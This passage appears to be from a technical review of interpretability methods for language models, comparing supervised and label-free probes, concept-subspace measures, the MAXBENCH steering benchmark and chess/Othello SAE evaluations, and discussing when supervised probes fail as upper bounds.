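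But the last row has the same scores as the tilted direction, even though the direction in that row is perfect. Its scores are imperfect because length alone predicts truth 75% of the time in the data. The measures can distinguish a bad direction from correlated concepts only if the evaluation data are balanced. Balancing them requires labels for both concepts, but only for the evaluation.

### Gender and profession

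Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They used three separate parts of the data to estimate the subspaces, train the classifiers and test them. The table compares logistic regression with LEACE, a supervised method designed to erase a concept from activations. It also includes random subspaces for profession and the best possible scores. All figures are in per cent.

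| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
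| Profession | Best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The two gender subspaces are equally accurate, but a new classifier still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy after the logistic regression subspace is removed. Several subspaces can therefore encode the same concept. Roger similarly found about twenty directions for truth by repeating CCS. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that one should not analyse a concept's geometry from a single high-accuracy subspace without also checking leakage.

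The profession subspaces also contain information about gender. A classifier predicts gender with 13.5% error from the logistic regression subspace and 4.6% error from a random subspace. The low error in the profession subspace is therefore not by itself evidence of strong entanglement, because gender is so widespread in these activations that almost any subspace of this size contains it. Measuring purity requires a random baseline of equal dimension, particularly for concepts with many values.

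Removing LEACE's profession subspace raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, but removing its gender subspace raises the error on profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this difference to the sizes of the subspaces, since a single direction is unlikely to overlap much with the directions for 28 professions. Some interference between the concepts is unavoidable if the professions also differ in their share of women.

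A second experiment shows that when a concept has too many values to collect, labels for a sample of them do not guarantee a subspace that works for the rest. Using HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. With LEACE, the subspace's retention was 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the whole activation. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers, still with 40 dimensions, raised retention to only 60.9%. At 700 of the model's 768 dimensions, retention reached 79.0%, but the subspace then also contained almost all the information about which speech sound was being spoken.

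All five estimators in the study are supervised. Naowarat and colleagues leave out principal components and sparse autoencoders because these cannot search for a given concept. But their four measures apply to any subspace, including the plane from a contrastive eigenproblem, a group of sparse autoencoder directions or a block from neighbour distance minimisation, and scoring these is the only step that needs labels. Papers on label-free probes mostly report accuracy, which corresponds to retention, so the other three measures are usually unknown for these probes.

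### Steering with concepts that have many values

*MAXBENCH* (September 2026), by Appapogu and colleagues, compares ten supervised and unsupervised methods on concepts with many values. It uses six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years) and four models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. For every instance, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word. Most methods start from the activations just before it, and for most of them the test has four steps:

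1. Find a subspace of $k$ directions, the columns of $L$, and a centre $b$. For most methods, $b$ is the average activation before a word for the concept.
2. Draw a random point $p = b + Lz$, where the entries of $z$ are independent and normally distributed.
3. While the model responds to an unrelated request, replace its activation $h$ with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha p$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
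4. Let another language model judge the response.

The judge gives each response up to two points each for clearly expressing the concept, being fluent, and following the request. The concept score measures exclusivity, since a subspace containing only animals should produce only animals. A fourth score, for diversity, measures completeness. It is an entropy over the instances and categories mentioned across all responses, also with a maximum of two, so a subspace that produces only dogs scores zero. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any one of them is low.

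| Method | Labels for the values | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Differences between class averages | yes | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Principal components | no | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Factor analysis | no | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | no | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
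| Sparse autoencoder | no | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single direction, concept against no concept | no | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | no | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Principal components and factor analysis, which models the activations as a few shared factors plus noise, did at least as well as the supervised probe on all four models. Their scores differ from the probe's by at most 0.1, and the scores have standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.50 across concepts and data splits, so the three methods are best treated as roughly equal. The sparse autoencoders scored below the probe on every model, and the mixture did so on every model except Qwen.

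Principal components use no labels for individual animals, but they are computed from activations that all come just before the name of an animal, so much of the variation in the data concerns which animal comes next. Collecting the data this way provides much of the information that labels would otherwise provide, as constructing contrast pairs does for CCS. The result for principal components is therefore less surprising than it looks. The autoencoders and the mixtures were trained on general text, and the concept data was used only to select their directions or region.

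The centre also matters. Appapogu and colleagues set the centre $b$ to zero for the autoencoders, and the other methods did consistently worse with the same setting. Some of the autoencoders' deficit may therefore come from the missing centre rather than their directions. Drawing points in random directions around the average activation already scored 1.39 on Gemma-3-1B, but only 0.31 to 0.63 on the other models, so a good centre is not enough for those models.

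On Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder scored slightly higher than the supervised probe on diversity (1.42 against 1.35) but lower on concept (0.96 against 1.18). Its responses covered many kinds of animals, plants and so on, but more of them lacked the concept than the probe's did. The mixture scored lower than the probe on both, with 1.17 for diversity and 0.74 for concept.

For days of the week, using the order of the days helps. A smooth curve through the average activations of all seven days scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.79 for both the linear probe and principal components. Fitting the curve requires labels and the order of the days. Averaged over all concepts, asking the model to include the concept scored higher than every other method on the three larger models.

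### Steering is a different test from reading

MAXBENCH measures whether points from a subspace make a model write about a concept, whereas probes usually identify which value is present in a given activation. The two tasks can require different directions, so a method can do well at one and badly at the other. Appapogu and colleagues also keep only the main directions of the linear probe's weights and discard everything that assigns an activation to "lion" or "horse", so they do not use the probe as a classifier.

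The random draws make the test even less informative about separation. Let $R$ be any rotation of the $k$ coordinates in the subspace. Then

$$b + (LR)z = b + L(Rz)$$

and $Rz$ has the same distribution as $z$. Every choice of perpendicular directions within a subspace therefore gets the same expected score. A method that finds exactly the right subspace but mixes all the concepts inside it loses nothing.

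This is also why the benchmark needs no label matching. It doesn't test whether the method can produce a particular animal, such as a lion, on request. A high score means that the subspace covers many animals and little else, but the method may not have found which part of the subspace represents which animal. The near-tie between principal components and supervised probes supports only the claim about what the subspace covers.

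### Board games

Board games can test how well a method reads many variables at once. A chess position has 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, and the rules determine the right label for every square. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) took small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games and compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes trained to read the state of the board.

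Coverage measures how well the best single SAE direction detects each property, such as a knight on a particular square. Board reconstruction measures how much of the position one can recover from directions that detect such properties with high precision. The autoencoders recovered a good part of the board, but the supervised probes did better on both measures.

Coverage uses labels to choose the best direction for every property, so the autoencoder benefits from the matching described above. The supervised probes still scored higher. Unlike MAXBENCH, the test requires the right value of each variable, and here the labels clearly helped.

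### When a supervised probe is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat the supervised probe as an upper limit. For example, the software package CCS-Lib, by Laurito and colleagues, trains logistic regression alongside its label-free probes as an "upper-bound". But the bound may not hold if the labels are wrong.

Suppose that a common misconception makes the labels wrong on 20% of the questions, and that the activations represent the misconception well. A supervised probe can then match the labels perfectly and be right 80% of the time. Compare it with a label-free probe that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the misconception. This probe agrees with the labels on

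$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the questions. Scored against the labels, the supervised probe wins by 26 points, although it is the worse truth probe by ten. Random labelling errors do less harm, because they do not point towards any particular wrong direction.

The experiments with Alice and Bob include an example of this. The floor of 0.53 is the AUROC of a supervised probe trained on Bob's wrong answers. CCS recovered 54% of the gap above that floor, for an AUROC of about 0.71. Even the weak CCS probe trained on all examples reached about 0.58. However, correct labels were used to set the sign of both CCS probes, and without them a user could have ended up with a probe whose sign was reversed.

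Correct labels can also mislead a probe if another concept varies with truth in the training data. Let the activation be $(s + \epsilon,\, h)$, where $\epsilon$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let truth $s$ and length $h$ have correlation $r$. A least-squares probe for $s$ gives the two entries weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{r\,\sigma^2}{1 - r^2}$$

A supervised linear probe for truth ignores length when the truth direction has no noise. When that direction has noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ and the correlation between truth and length is $r = 0.5$, the probe's weight on length is two thirds of its weight on truth, because length then helps to predict truth.

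| Probe | Test data with the same correlation | Balanced test data |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, trained with labels | 87% | 79% |
| Truth direction alone | 84% | 84% |

A label-free method that happened to find the truth direction would score lower than a supervised probe on data like the training set, but higher on balanced data. Label-free probes have no general advantage, because this kind of correlation also shifts the direction they find, as earlier examples showed. But the supervised score in the first column is not an upper limit for the second.

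Mallen and colleagues studied a correlation of this kind that balancing cannot remove. In Alice's contexts, the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so the labels fit both. In later layers, some supervised probes trained on these labels predicted the model's output in Bob's contexts instead of the right answer. CCS and CRC-TPC rarely did so, and their performance on Alice's easy questions was a good indicator of their performance on Bob's hard ones. They transferred less well on average than the supervised probes, but on three datasets (addition, subtraction and science questions) CRC-TPC transferred better than logistic regression on the same contrast pairs.

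The limit can fail because of overfitting, even when the labels are correct and the test data resemble the training data. In the study of biographies, a classifier for profession reached 74.7% on the whole BERT activation and 77.7% on the smaller subspace from logistic regression. The full activation contains all the information in the subspace, but its extra dimensions give the classifier more ways to fit noise. A label-free method that discards those dimensions could in principle help a classifier in the same way.

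A supervised probe trained on plenty of correct labels from the same kind of text as the test set gives a better upper limit. Mallen and colleagues trained logistic regression on the right answers in Bob's contexts, and it recovered 98% of the gap. Users of unsupervised probes lack these labels, so they can't compute this limit.
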